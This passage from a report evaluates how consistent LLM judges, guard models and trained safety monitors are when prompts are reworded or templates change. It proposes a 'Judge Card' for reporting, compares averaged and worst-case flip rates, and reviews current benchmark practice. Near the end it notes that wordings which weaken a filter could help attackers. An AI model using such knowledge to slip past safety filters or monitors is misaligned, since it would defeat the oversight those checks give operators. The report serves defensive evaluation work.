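Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reflect their judgement about which failures matter most. They tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini ranked first among the four main judges in nearly all of them. The size of the gaps between scores is more arbitrary, because they chose the factor of 5 to put the worst score near zero. With that factor, the worst result scored 0.03 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70. Without it, they would score 0.81 and 0.94 respectively. The paper's statement that judges differ "by more than a factor of 20" therefore depends on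 the scale chosen.

The scores also vary between tests. Gemini 3 Flash has a range because the score depends on how its parse failures are counted.

| Judge | First test | Later repeat | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

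One PIS is not enough to choose a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from "Unreliable" to "Fragile" when the team collected the data again with the same policy, and it had the highest score under the second policy.

### The Judge Card

The score is one line of a Judge Card, a standard form for reporting how a judge performed. The card is more useful than the score because it keeps the measurements separate and records the test conditions. It lists the model version and date, the policy and test items, the temperature, the method for reading answers, and the number of repeats. It also reports the repeat noise, the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite, the number of changes from strict to lenient and from lenient to strict, and the parse failures. Readers who disagree with the score's weights can ignore it or calculate their own.

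The card was designed for LLM judges that run on a provider's servers. For a guard model, it should also include the reference token sequence, the serving software version, the threshold, and the false negative and false positive rates. The error rates are needed because a judge that is consistently wrong could still have excellent results on the rest of the card.

### Average or worst case

A team that tests 12 formats can report the average flip rate or the result of the worst format. The average suits an operator who plans to reword a prompt once, and the range suits someone comparing scores from different papers. The operator of a safety filter may also want the worst case, along with the number of formats tried. The team can report both figures and the full list of results without running more tests.

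Operators who average scores over several prompts should test the averaged system, since it can behave quite differently from the individual prompts. Weng, Li and Martin scored predictions with a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The middle-ranking prompt always did worse than giving every image a score of 50%. Averaging all 15 prompts beat the best single prompt in 13 of 14 cases. Averaging only three typically gave 60% of the improvement over the middle-ranking prompt that averaging all 15 did.

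They also found that results from one benchmark may not hold on another. A single prompt chosen and calibrated with labelled examples beat a calibrated average for all seven models on new images from the same benchmark, but the average won for six of the seven on a different benchmark. Thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe inputs on the first benchmark flagged more than 5% on the second, averaged over the models. A team should therefore test on more than one source of data, including texts from its own traffic.

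### Cost and when to repeat the test

Computing costs are modest. Running each of 1,000 items three times unchanged and once in each of 12 variations takes 15,000 calls. At 1,000 tokens per prompt, the 15 million input tokens would cost about $38 with GPT-4o and less than $4 with Llama 4 Maverick, based on the prices in *Judge Reliability Harness*. Long agent records or judges that write out their reasoning would cost more.

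People's time is the larger expense. Weng and colleagues generated new rewrites of the policy for each item, which multiplied the number to check. A small team can instead write three or four versions of each kind of rewrite, have them checked once and use them for every item. A single version isn't enough, because its wording might skew the result.

Comparing tokens is quick enough to do before every release. It matters most after an update to the tokenizer or the serving software, even if the model hasn't changed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a model whose template is a Python program that produces tokens directly. vLLM wrote its own versions in Python and Rust, so there are now several implementations that could start producing different tokens.

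The team should repeat the full test whenever the model, the policy or the program that prepares the text changes. For a hosted model, running the same few hundred items every week would reveal a large shift after an unannounced update, provided the team knows how much the verdicts normally vary between identical runs.

### What benchmarks and developers report now

Current guard-model benchmarks usually give results for one format. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made with NVIDIA, ran each model on the same 7,232 prompts at temperature zero. It followed each developer's documented format where there was one and published every prompt it added, which is more than many papers do. But it reports no results for alternative formats or wordings.

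That omission matters most for models that need the user to supply a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each type of model, so the scores partly reflect its wording. Testing just these models with a second wording would give readers some idea of how much the wording affects the scores.

A published prompt doesn't always show which tokens the model received. The WildGuard prompt, for example, begins with a written start token, so the model could have received one start token or two, depending on whether the tokenizer was set to add its own.

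Unusually, Young reports how accuracy changes with the format, though only for five of the ten guard models and with the interpretation problems described above. The main results may also contain a template error. Young gave the guard models "model-specific system prompts", but Llama Guard's policy belongs in the user turn. The Llama Guard models caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful prompts. The many jailbreak attempts in the test set could also explain these low figures, and a published token sequence would help readers check for a template error.

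Some developers run small checks. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports that a trained monitor performed equally well with a paraphrased prompt, and when answering "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0. Training also made the monitor's answers more consistent between the two output formats.

Evidence on model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, is indirect. Chatterjee and colleagues observed in 2024 that the cards and announcements of widely used language models often did not analyze prompt sensitivity. A year later, Pinneri and Louizos wrote that work on guard models had paid less attention to consistency under rewording than to catching explicit harm. Neither paper counted guard-model cards, and no survey of current ones appears to exist.

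Developers of guard models are in the best position to test robustness to formatting, because they know the training format and already have labelled test data. They could publish a table showing the excess flip rate for common rewrites and the damage from common template errors. But they have an incentive to choose easy variations, so independent testers should choose some of the variations too. Benchmark makers should publish the same figures for their judges, measured with the policy the benchmark uses.

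Operators may have good reason to keep their prompts and policies private, because a list of wordings that weaken a filter could help attackers. Publishing average flip rates and error rates reveals much less, and an operator could share the details with an auditor.
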